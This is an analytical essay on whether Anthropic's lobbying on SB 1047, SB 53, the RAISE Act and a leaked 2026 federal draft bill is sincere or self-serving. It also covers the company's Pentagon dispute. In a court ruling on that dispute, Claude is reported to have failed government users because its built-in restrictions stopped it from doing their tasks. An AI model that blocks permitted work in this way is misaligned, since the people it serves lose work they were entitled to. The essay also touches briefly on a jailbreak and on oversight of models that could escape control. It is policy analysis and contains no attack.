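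The thresholds in the measures Anthropic backed or proposed don't support Sacks's complaint about startups. A startup that builds a product on Claude, or adapts an open model on a small budget, uses far fewer than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's 2026 proposal for a federal law lowers the threshold to 10²⁵, but covers only companies that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

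Startups might still pay indirectly if developers pass on their costs or if investors avoid companies that expect to cross a threshold. These effects should be small for SB 53, which mostly requires documents. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations made the opposite complaint to Sacks's. They objected that SB 53 left out small developers, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small firm with a powerful model. They may have been using any argument that would slow the bill, but their objection would be odd if the law protected large companies from new competitors.

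Complying with SB 53 would cost Anthropic very little. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic said the requirements would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed. Endorsing such requirements resembles the tactic that the former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues. But Anthropic's main rivals would not pay much more to comply. A California State Senate press release said the bill codified voluntary commitments that Meta, Google and OpenAI had also made. The law costs the most for large developers that made these commitments but have not kept them.

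Its penalties are also light. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed what legislators had cut from an earlier, stricter version of the bill "to address opposition concerns". The cuts included independent audits from 2030, fines of up to $10 million, whistleblower protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers. The committee listed Anthropic as a supporter and did not attribute any of these cuts to it.

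Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three days after the amended text appeared. One of the cuts, the removal of contractors, matched a change Anthropic had wanted in 2024. But in its endorsement, Anthropic also called for regulators to be able to update the rules, shortly after legislators had removed a power of that kind. The documents show that Anthropic was content with the weaker bill, but they don't show that it caused the weakening.

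### New York's RAISE Act

Anthropic was less friendly to the RAISE Act, a similar bill in New York. The version the state legislature passed in 2025 required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in SB 53. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Encode, an advocacy group that defended the bill, said the bill created no new regulator.

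Clark warned that smaller companies could face multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations. He also said that key definitions were unclear, that the state might penalize a company for a faulty safety plan without first letting the company fix it, and that the 72-hour limit was too short.

The bill's sponsor replied that financial firms already had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and that a short first notice would be enough. The sponsor added that courts usually reserve the largest fines for severe violations, and accused lobbyists of falsely claiming that the bill burdened startups.

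The sponsor was right about small companies, given the bill's $100 million threshold. Clark's other complaints may have been fair, and Anthropic has been consistent about the deadline, asking for 15 days in both 2024 and 2026. But those complaints concern burdens on companies of Anthropic's size. A few months before Sacks accused Anthropic of harming startups, Clark was using startups to argue against fines that Anthropic could have faced. Of everything in the public record, this looks most like a private interest in Yandle's "Baptist costumes".

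### State laws, Europe and the unnamed sources

Sacks has a better case on the proposed ten-year block on state AI laws. Anthropic's own proposals exempt small companies, but other states' laws on hiring software or chatbots might not. By opposing the block, Anthropic helped preserve all those laws, including ones it had no part in writing. Following many sets of rules will be harder for a startup with ten employees than for Anthropic.

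That doesn't mean the harm to startups was deliberate. Anthropic opposed the block even though it would have spared the company from complying with SB 53 and whatever California passed next.

In June 2026 Anthropic set out when it would accept a federal law that overrides state AI laws. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that it wanted Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. In its written terms, Anthropic also asked that the federal law be at least as strong as the strongest measures it was proposing, and that it override state law only on the specific matters it covered. Complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. A company looking for a shield would not choose these terms, although the federal bill Anthropic drafted later that year is a better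 guide to what it would settle for.

There is less public evidence from Europe. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models has a chapter on dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic signed the code, as did OpenAI and Google. Samin reports that in May 2025 someone warned Anthropic's board that the company planned to join other developers in weakening or killing the code. He does not name the source, and he claims only that someone raised a concern about a plan. Anthropic's signature doesn't disprove the claim, since a company can sign a text it first tried to weaken.

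The same caution applies to what Samin's unnamed sources say about SB 1047, though one detail fits the public record. He reports that Anthropic's leaders argued to staff against supporting any state bill because a "patchwork" of state laws would be terrible. Anthropic also used the word "patchwork" when it endorsed SB 53.

### The June 2026 framework

By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for binding rules, saying it was time "to go beyond transparency" (Quartz, 2026). Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, which the Arizona Daily Star counted among his strongest calls yet.

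In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that large developers test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates research in ways that worsen the other three. Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and engage an independent evaluator, who would read the unredacted report and publish a review. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, so the $1 million cap in SB 53 would not apply. Contractors, whom Anthropic had wanted to leave out of SB 1047's whistleblower rules, would get protected ways to raise concerns.

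The framework departs from the steady drift toward fewer constraints that Samin had described. It came 22 months after Anthropic told Newsom that stricter rules might make sense in two to three years, which supports the company's claim that it had objected to the timing of strict rules, not to the rules themselves.

A cynic would say that Anthropic favoured strict tests in 2023, when nobody was about to impose them, asked for weaker enforcement when California was about to vote, and returned to strict rules after the danger had passed. But in June 2026 Anthropic could not have been sure that nobody would act on its proposal. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that two members of Congress had a bipartisan AI bill in draft at the time, and that OpenAI had published its own blueprint for federal rules on 2 June.

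The power to block models is weaker in the framework than Amodei's essay suggests. Anthropic offers it as one of several approaches and says governments could start with something lighter. In the version it describes, an agency could stop a developer from releasing further models if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe. One of the optional safeguards would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. With that safeguard, the agency would have no grounds to step in if a developer and a competent evaluator both wrongly thought a model was safe. In 2023, Amodei wanted models to pass set standards before release.

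Anthropic recognizes that companies will look for lenient evaluators. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and perhaps assign them at random. A safety advocate could reasonably ask why random assignment is only a suggestion.

LeCun would find more to object to in this framework than in the cyberattack report. Its risk test takes a developer's active safeguards into account. Anthropic can filter what Claude's users ask and cut off dangerous users, while people who download a model can remove its protections. A large open model could therefore fail the test when an equally capable closed one passes. That would give Anthropic an advantage, and it might also reflect a real difference in danger. The framework does not ban open models, and Fortune quoted Amodei in August 2026 as wanting rules that "leave room for open-weights models".

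Amodei also said that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. The thresholds support the claim about smaller companies. The claim about frontier companies is less certain, because a company that already publishes detailed safety reports would have less new work to do than a rival that does not. Sacks answered that "a DMV for AI" would leave models queuing for approval and handicap America against China. The delay he objected to would also affect Anthropic's models.

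### Other AI companies on the same measures

The table compares the public positions of five developers. It relies mainly on Stein-Perlman's survey of September 2025.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Sought changes, then leaned in favour without formal support | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Opposed | Musk endorsed it |
| SB 53 | Supported | Opposed | No position found | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed | No position found |
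| RAISE Act | Criticized | No position found | Its trade groups opposed it | Its trade groups opposed it | No position found |
| Federal block on state laws | Opposed | Supported | Supported, with light federal rules | Supported | No position found |
| EU code of practice | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed only the safety and security chapter |

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047. If the bill had protected large developers from competition, at least one of them should have welcomed it. OpenAI argued publicly that the federal government should handle such matters (Fortune, 2024). Musk called supporting the bill "a tough call", but he backed it more plainly than Anthropic did. Fourteen months later, he sided with Sacks against Anthropic.

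Anthropic was the most consistent of the five developers, though not always the most willing to accept regulation. That supports Stein-Perlman's judgment that it is better than its rivals. It is weak evidence of whether Anthropic supports enough regulation, because a company can support more than rivals that want almost none and still support too little.

### Who would have paid

The next table compares the burden each request would impose with what one would expect from a sincere company, a company that wants a reputation for caution, and a company that wants self-serving rules. It leaves out the critics' different standards because those standards don't predict what Anthropic asks for.

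| Anthropic's position | Who would bear the cost | If sincere | If protecting its reputation | If seeking self-serving rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests (2023) | All developers, and small ones most for their size | Expected | Expected while no vote was near | Expected, as a barrier to entry |
| Fewer penalties before harm (SB 1047) | The public, if the penalties would have worked; large developers save | Possible, if it distrusted the state's judgment | Expected once a rule might bind it | Expected |
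| No customer checks (SB 1047) | The public, if the checks would have worked; cloud companies save | Hard to explain unless the checks were redundant | No clear prediction | Expected, as a favour to an investor |
| Higher threshold for adapting models (SB 1047) | Nobody directly; startups save | Expected | Expected | Not expected |
| Support for SB 53 | Large developers with poor disclosure; Anthropic very little | Expected | Expected | Expected, because it is cheap |
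| Criticism of the RAISE Act | The public, if heavier fines would have worked; large developers save | Possible, but not the claim about small companies | Expected | Expected |
| Opposition to blocking state laws | Anthropic, its rivals and startups covered by other state laws | Expected | Expected | Not expected, unless state laws hurt rivals more |
| Advanced AI Framework (2026) | Large developers, especially those with open models or poor disclosure | Expected | Possible, if it doubts that Congress will act | Possible, if it can comply more easily than rivals |

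Concern for reputation fits almost every row, but largely because it predicts so little. The rows that best separate the explanations support different ones. If Anthropic wanted self-serving rules, it had no good reason to spare people who adapt other companies' models or to defend state laws that applied to itself. But its claim to New Yorkers that a bill for companies spending $100 million on computing power endangered small firms is hard to reconcile with sincerity.

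This record gives little support to Sacks's version of capture. From 2024 onward, Anthropic's own proposals put the direct costs on large developers, and his remaining evidence is mostly about state laws that other people wrote. The safety advocates' case is better supported for 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic repeatedly resisted giving officials the power to overrule a developer's judgment about safety. Anthropic partly dropped that resistance in the framework.

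A sincere company should also sometimes accept a rule that hurts it more than it hurts its competitors. None of these provisions would clearly be harder for Anthropic to meet than for Google or OpenAI.

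## The draft federal bill leaked in October 2026

Anthropic wrote its letters, testimony and essays knowing that customers, recruits and journalists would read them. If it wanted a reputation for caution, it had reason to sound stricter in them than it was. A bill drafted for congressional staff is different, because its readers can turn it into law and its writer has to settle questions that an essay can leave open, such as who can block dangerous models, how bad the danger has to be and who can overrule whom.

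Until autumn 2026, claims about Anthropic's private lobbying rested mainly on Samin's unnamed sources. On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The company confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

Even a private draft isn't a perfect guide to what a company wants, because anyone who gives a document to several congressional offices knows that it may leak, and the text may reflect what those offices wanted to see. But the leak let critics compare Anthropic's private requests with its public ones, clause by clause.

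### How the government could have stopped a model

The draft put Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 into legislative language. According to Chen Yuli's analysis for the Chinese business site Huxiu, *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), the main duties of large developers would be to write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department within 15 days.

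Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and check the developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce.

Commerce would then have to petition a federal court in Washington and make the case itself, because it could not order the developer to stop. As Stanciuc reported, the court could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

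Hashim also noted that the court would have to decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model has a 1 per cent chance, over the next few years, of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, two hundred times the draft's threshold. A judge might still rule that a 1 per cent chance spread over several years is not an imminent risk. Many of the catastrophes Anthropic warns about would look like this until shortly before they happened.

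Chen objected that no publicly known AI accident has reached the draft's thresholds. The objection is weaker than it sounds because the thresholds apply to risk, not damage that has already happened. Still, Commerce would have no earlier disaster of that size to cite before a sceptical judge.

### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act and California law

The main AI safety bill already before Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The table compares the draft with that bill and California's SB 53. The FRONTIER column is based on Hashim's comparison.

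| Subject | Leaked draft | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Required, but they certify themselves | Required, with standards and licensing | Not required |
| Blocking a model | Commerce must persuade a federal court that catastrophe is imminent | Less difficult than under the draft | No such power; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden, and states may not suspend a model on grounds of catastrophic risk | Overridden in much the same way, but without the ban on suspending models | Would be overridden by either bill |
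| Security, and models that escape control | Stronger than FRONTIER | Weaker than the draft | Developers describe their own measures |

The rules on evaluators are probably the draft's biggest weakness. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft's rule against paying for a particular result would not prevent this, because a developer that disliked a strict evaluator could hire a different one next time.

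The leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act treat state laws more similarly than the anger at Anthropic might suggest. Both would override SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, and leave child safety laws alone. Any objection to losing those three laws therefore also applies to the FRONTIER Act. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also ban state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because it might cause a catastrophe.

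The figures of $1 billion and 50 people come from California's SB 53. They help define the catastrophes that a developer must plan for and write about under that law, so a high threshold mostly means less paperwork. The draft uses them to determine when the government may act, and it also requires the risk to be imminent, which makes acting even harder. But SB 53 gives California no power to block a model and requires no outside evaluators, so on both points Anthropic was proposing more than the law it had already accepted.

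Hashim credited the draft for its rules on company security and for addressing containment failures and AI that automates AI research. But the draft left automated research, one of the four dangers in Anthropic's framework, out of its grounds for blocking a model. Developers would have had duties concerning it, though Commerce could not have gone to court over it unless it also threatened one of the three listed kinds of disaster.

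The draft would also have been hard to update. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so once the state laws were gone, only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim found this indefensible from Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, might arrive in 2027. Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI argued more generally that a federal law overriding state safety laws should at least set up a system that can change over time.

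### Whether it would have made a dangerous model harder to stop

Calvin argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model. Hashim thought it arguably also made dangerous releases harder to prevent. The draft does create a new power to block models, so whether they are right depends on what the government can already do.

In June 2026, four months before the leak, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just released, and the company shut off access to both. Techdirt reported that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had tipped off the government.

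If the draft's ban on other agencies covered export controls, it would have removed the tool the administration had just used. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said the new court procedure "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". Chen also read the ban narrowly, as applying only when an agency halted a frontier model on its own authority, but that is close to what happened in June. Courts might have had to decide which reading was right.

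If Cimino's reading is right, the federal government would have kept its existing powers and gained another. Calvin's claim would then be true mainly of the states, which would have lost the power to suspend a model in return for a federal procedure that might rarely succeed. On the broader reading, Calvin's claim is also true of the federal government. Under either reading, the draft was a bad deal for a state that wanted to be able to act when the federal government would not.

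### Safety advocates were angrier than accelerationists

*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic, long seen as the lab that promotes safety, as on the defensive. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether it could enforce them against everyone. Hashim, who quoted Mowshowitz, attributed the draft to Anthropic's desire to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it.

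Hashim also counted Alex Bores among the draft's critics. Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which the draft would have overridden, so his opposition was about as predictable as Sacks's opposition to state laws. It is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. The complaints about particular clauses are more useful because readers can check them against the text, no matter who makes them.

Accelerationists had less to say about the draft bill. The critics whom Stanciuc and Hashim quoted were all on the safety side. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported that some social media users wondered whether Anthropic's regulatory strategy would disadvantage open-source competitors. It also cited Sacks's warning that safeguards for advanced AI could burden smaller companies and independent developers more, but he was discussing a separate proposal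 for a computing threshold.

Chen is not in Sacks's camp but made the argument closest to Sacks's. Chen thought the rules would be cheapest to follow for companies already in the market, while latecomers would have to pay an absurdly high price to enter.

Accelerationists may have been content to let Anthropic's allies attack it. They may also have found little to dislike in the draft, since it would have overridden state laws and made federal intervention difficult. On the line with two thresholds, the draft seems to have been much closer to what accelerationists will tolerate than Anthropic's public proposals are. That would count against the view that the company holds one steady position in the middle and is attacked from both sides for it.

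### Cimino's reply

Cimino answered within days. His biggest concession was on preemption. He said the wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He wanted any override of state law to be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and to come only with a very strong federal standard. The revision would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere.

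Mowshowitz thought this was better than standing by the text but still unacceptable, because the draft did not set a very strong federal standard. That seems right, since even a narrow override is a bad exchange if the federal law that replaces state laws relies on evaluators who certify themselves.

Cimino defended the basic design of the blocking procedure. He called halting a model a substantial power that needs safeguards against abuse, but agreed that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical risks.

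Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, where a court can reasonably weigh harms against benefits, while some mistakes with AI could be permanent. He also pointed out that under the workplace law a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The comparison therefore supports what he wanted for AI, which was a formal power to take a model down first, with a fast challenge in court afterwards. He thought the improvised use of export controls in June had damaged relations with allies.

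Cimino was most flexible about the thresholds. He noted that they came from California law and did not excuse companies from liability, but said it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz accepted that the old thresholds were a compromise between worried people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher. He thought recent incidents had strengthened the case for lowering them.

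### Amodei's statement in December

On 7 December Dario Amodei replied on X to a critic who doubted that Anthropic would support strong rules. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) carried a full translation of the reply. Amodei wrote that some congressional offices had asked for the framework in formal language. He told his team to go ahead because he wanted to show that Anthropic was serious about the framework and wasn't just posing in public.

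He admitted that Anthropic should not have packaged the language so that it looked like a complete bill, and that the text overrode too much state law. He also said he had not read it, because the company was not seriously pushing to pass it. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it in Washington. For SB 1047, he said, he had spent hours a day on the text.

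EconoTimes summarized this as a team exceeding its task, but Amodei wrote that he had told the team to proceed and that the mistakes were ultimately his responsibility.

*Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026) quoted Anthropic's October statement that "these are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." By December, Amodei was describing the draft bill as not even a starting point for negotiations over AI safety legislation in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. The company may have been referring in October to the framework's policies and not to the draft's wording. But a congressional aide who received a bill from Anthropic would naturally have assumed that Anthropic wanted it.

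Amodei still defended sending such decisions through the courts. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may never have to work carefully and may approve models too easily, while one that must justify its decisions to a court tends to be stricter. Requiring court review could therefore be the tougher option, even though it looks like protection for Anthropic.

He has a point about accountability, because an agency that can do what it likes can also go easy on a favoured company. But his argument supports having judges review the government's decisions, which Mowshowitz's proposal would also allow, after a temporary stop. His argument doesn't justify telling a judge to give no weight to the government's experts, or listing the harms of blocking a model but not the harms of failing to block it, as the draft does.

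### Which developers would have gained

Most of the disputed clauses would have helped every frontier developer. Google and OpenAI would have benefited as much as Anthropic from lenient evaluators, a high bar for blocking, freedom from state rules and a Commerce Department unable to set standards. A firm trying to raise its rivals' costs would not ask for these clauses, so they fit corrosive capture much better.

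The ban on action by other agencies comes closest to a special favour. It would have applied to everyone, but it would have helped Anthropic most, as the company most at risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that when Anthropic published its framework in June, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk and preparing to sell shares to the public. A sudden order to switch off its best model would have been especially damaging then. Even so, the ban would not have put any new burden on Anthropic's competitors. If Cimino is right that export controls would have survived, the ban also would not have protected Anthropic from a repeat of June.

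Cimino described the target as a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, so open models might have fared worse than closed ones, as they might under the framework.

Chen's argument that the rules would act as an entrance ticket is less convincing. By Chen's count, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are large enough for the framework to cover. If the draft kept the framework's thresholds and the new duties cost $20 million a year, a company at the $1 billion research threshold would pay an extra 2 per cent on top of its research spending. The $20 million is an invented figure, but the real cost would have to be many times larger to keep out a company that could afford to train such models.

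Some clauses would have burdened Anthropic in ways that SB 53 does not. Outside evaluators would have been legally required to report it to the government within 72 hours, it would have had to meet binding security rules, and a court could have blocked Claude. But the other large developers would have faced the same burdens, so even here Anthropic was not accepting a rule that would hurt it more than its competitors.

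### Capture, compromise or carelessness

The best evidence that the draft was self-serving is how it differed from Anthropic's own framework. The draft overrode state laws more broadly than the terms Quartz reported in June. It let evaluators certify themselves, while the framework had suggested government ratings or random assignment. It allowed the government to act only if a catastrophe was imminent, while one version of the framework allowed it to act over missing reports alone.

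All three changes favored developers, which one would not expect from honest misjudgments. The framework did say that governments could begin with something lighter, which partly excuses the narrower blocking power but not the other two changes.

Still, no law passed, so the draft can't prove that capture occurred. It doesn't establish intent either. Its better security rules would be odd if its only purpose were to protect the industry, though a company that already has good security might not mind a law requiring it.

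Anthropic may have written the draft to suit what Congress might pass. Republicans controlled Congress when the draft circulated and had done little to regulate AI. In June, according to The Next Web, lawmakers were negotiating a deal to trade limits on state AI laws for online safety legislation. Anthropic might reasonably have concluded that Congress would not pass any federal rules without preempting state laws. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Democrats would take over both chambers in January 2027, but the company could not have counted on that when it wrote the text.

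The FRONTIER Act is a problem for this explanation because it already had a Republican sponsor, overrode many of the same state laws, and required licensed evaluators. Anthropic would need to show that dropping the licences, or adding the ban on state suspensions, would win votes that Obernolte and Trahan could not. This is possible, since the FRONTIER Act had not passed either, but neither Cimino nor Amodei argued it. Amodei's account suggests the opposite, because he called the draft a translation of the framework and not a deal shaped for Congress.

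Carelessness explains the preemption language better. Amodei says Anthropic played a key part in passing the country's strongest state AI law, in Illinois. He presumably means SB 315, which the leaked draft would have overridden. A company that spends months helping to pass a law and then circulates a bill to cancel it may be cynical, or one of its teams may not be paying attention to what another has been doing. Amodei also says Anthropic wrote an earlier, stronger draft that fed into SB 53. If so, Anthropic has at least once asked privately for more than it got, though he did not publish that draft with his statement.

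But carelessness can't explain the whole draft. Cimino and Amodei both defended using courts as a deliberate choice, and Cimino argued for a meaningful legal standard while admitting that this one might be too demanding. Preemption had also been among the most bitterly contested questions in AI policy since at least 2025. If Amodei didn't read that part, the draft is weak evidence of what he personally wanted, but it shows what his policy staff considered acceptable to send to Congress. People drafting in a hurry are also more likely to notice a clause that would hurt their employer than one that would help it.

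The most plausible explanation is a mix of carelessness and self-interest. Anthropic seems to have wanted the federal government to have real power over dangerous models, feared how this administration might use it, and let that fear shape the details without much checking. People outside Anthropic can share part of that fear. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026), for example, treated the June order as further evidence that AI needs a more stable regulatory system. Limits on arbitrary power can benefit the public as well as the company, but they don't require letting evaluators certify themselves. That clause is the hardest to defend except as a convenience to developers.

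In the worked example, a self-serving company was 3.5 times as likely as a sincere one to make a weaker request in private. A sincere company can also send out a bad draft in a hurry, so Amodei's explanation should lower that ratio, but not to 1. He now says that Anthropic will support mandatory audits, evaluators with employee-like access, and federal law that mainly sets a minimum for the states. He isn't sure the company will write legislative language again, so the next test may be whether it backs a bill that licenses the evaluators.

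## What Anthropic has spent, given up and gained

Anthropic lost little by circulating a weak draft bill and later disowning parts of it. Acts that lost it money or influence could be better evidence of its motives. Economists call an act a costly signal if an insincere actor would lose too much by imitating it.

An expensive act isn't necessarily a costly signal, because it can pay for itself. Suppose an act costs a company c and earns it g through a better reputation, and its leaders value the principle behind the act at a further v. A purely commercial company will go ahead if g is greater than c, and a sincere one if g + v is greater than c. We can therefore distinguish them by the act only when c lies between g and g + v. For example, both would make a $10 million gesture that they expected to bring in $30 million of new business. The relevant costs and gains are those the company expected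 when it decided, which may differ a lot from the actual ones.

### The refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic's best candidate for a costly signal is its refusal, in February 2026, to let the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms governing the Pentagon's use had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to lift its restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans.

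On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Congress created that designation to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

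The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. Particle News put Anthropic's annualized revenue in February at about $14 billion, so each year of the agreement was worth less than 1 per cent of annual revenue. A commercial company might well give that up for good publicity.

The threatened blacklisting was far more serious. Anthropic told the court that the full measures would cost it at least half, and possibly all, of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies moved to stop using Claude. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. These figures come from Anthropic's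 own declarations in a case where it had to show harm, but the court noted that the government had not rebutted the revenue estimate.

Anthropic has avoided most of that loss so far. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled that they were illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic in this way.

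A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion under a different law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had good reason to worry that Claude might not perform as needed, partly because Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The 2–1 ruling supports limits on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to do so.

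The Pentagon began moving its AI workflows off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts, and by June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of them, Fortune (2026) reported.

### Whether an insincere company would have refused

When Amodei refused, he faced an explicit threat and a deadline, and no court had yet intervened. He may have expected a judge to step in, or Hegseth to back down. Neither hope was unreasonable, since the Pentagon kept negotiating even after the designation, and one of its officials wrote on 4 March that the two sides were "very close". But even if Anthropic saw only a 20 per cent chance of losing $3 billion, the expected cost would have been $600 million, three times the full value of the agreement.

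Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal around the time Anthropic lost its own. This suggests that a typical AI company facing a similar choice would not have refused. But OpenAI had less to lose by agreeing, because its reputation depended less on restraint. If Anthropic had agreed, some of its staff and customers might have concluded that it would give up its principles for business, so a shrewd company with Anthropic's reputation also had a commercial reason to refuse.

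The Pentagon offered a version of this explanation when Under Secretary Emil Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own public relations. Amodei did air his views in an essay and an interview during the talks. But in private he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a company looking mainly for a public fight would have had little reason to do. Lin also found that the emails had stayed respectful throughout.

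The refusal also counts against Ellen's suspicion, from 2025, that Anthropic said little about government surveillance to avoid losing business. A few months later, Anthropic risked a great deal of business over that issue.

I think the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about some things besides revenue.

The dispute over how a customer could use Claude is much weaker evidence about why Anthropic lobbies as it does. The charge of regulatory capture concerns rules for developers, and people who hold firm on autonomous weapons can still shape a clause about evaluators to their own advantage.

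It is unclear whether the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic partly because the company supported regulation. Amodei told staff in a leaked memo that this support was one reason the Pentagon disliked the company. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Lin did find retaliation for speech, but the speech was mainly about military use and surveillance.

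### Lobbyists, elections and Leicht's four roles

Days after the designation, Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with strong ties to the Trump administration, according to a Bloomberg item carried in Ben's Bites' *Filing*. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reports that Amodei later attended Trump's summit for AI executives and dined privately with Trump beforehand. Almost any company in such trouble would have done the same, so these efforts reveal little about Anthropic's motives, though they suggest it wanted the quarrel to end.

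Anthropic has also funded political groups that support AI regulation. Their opponents include Leading the Future, an accelerationist super PAC. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it stays independent of candidates. Public First, a safety-minded super PAC, formed in response to Leading the Future.

Money of this kind is weak evidence of sincerity, because the self-interested industries Stigler described would also pay for the rules they wanted. It is also a small expense for Anthropic. Even a $100 million contribution would equal about thirteen hours of sales at the company's third-quarter rate of revenue.

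The direction of the spending is more informative. Anthropic funded the side opposing Leading the Future, which makes little sense for a company that simply wanted to escape regulation, since it could have kept its money and let Leading the Future oppose the rules. The spending could still make sense for a company that expects some law to pass and wants a say in its details. Anthropic has said it wants "flexible" regulation, which a safety advocate could take to mean rules that never force a costly decision.

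Leicht, writing before the Pentagon dispute, thought Anthropic was trying to play four conflicting roles: building frontier models, publishing evidence about what they can do, campaigning for particular laws and keeping its distance from the Trump administration. Sceptical officials can discount evidence from a company that campaigns for laws, and can dismiss its policy advice as partisan if it is at odds with the president. Friction with the administration can also hurt Anthropic's business, which is why officials listen to Anthropic at all.

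He advised the company to cut back on politics and focus on providing information. He argued that few others could credibly report that a small AI accident had nearly been a large one, while the success of SB 53 probably hadn't depended much on Anthropic.

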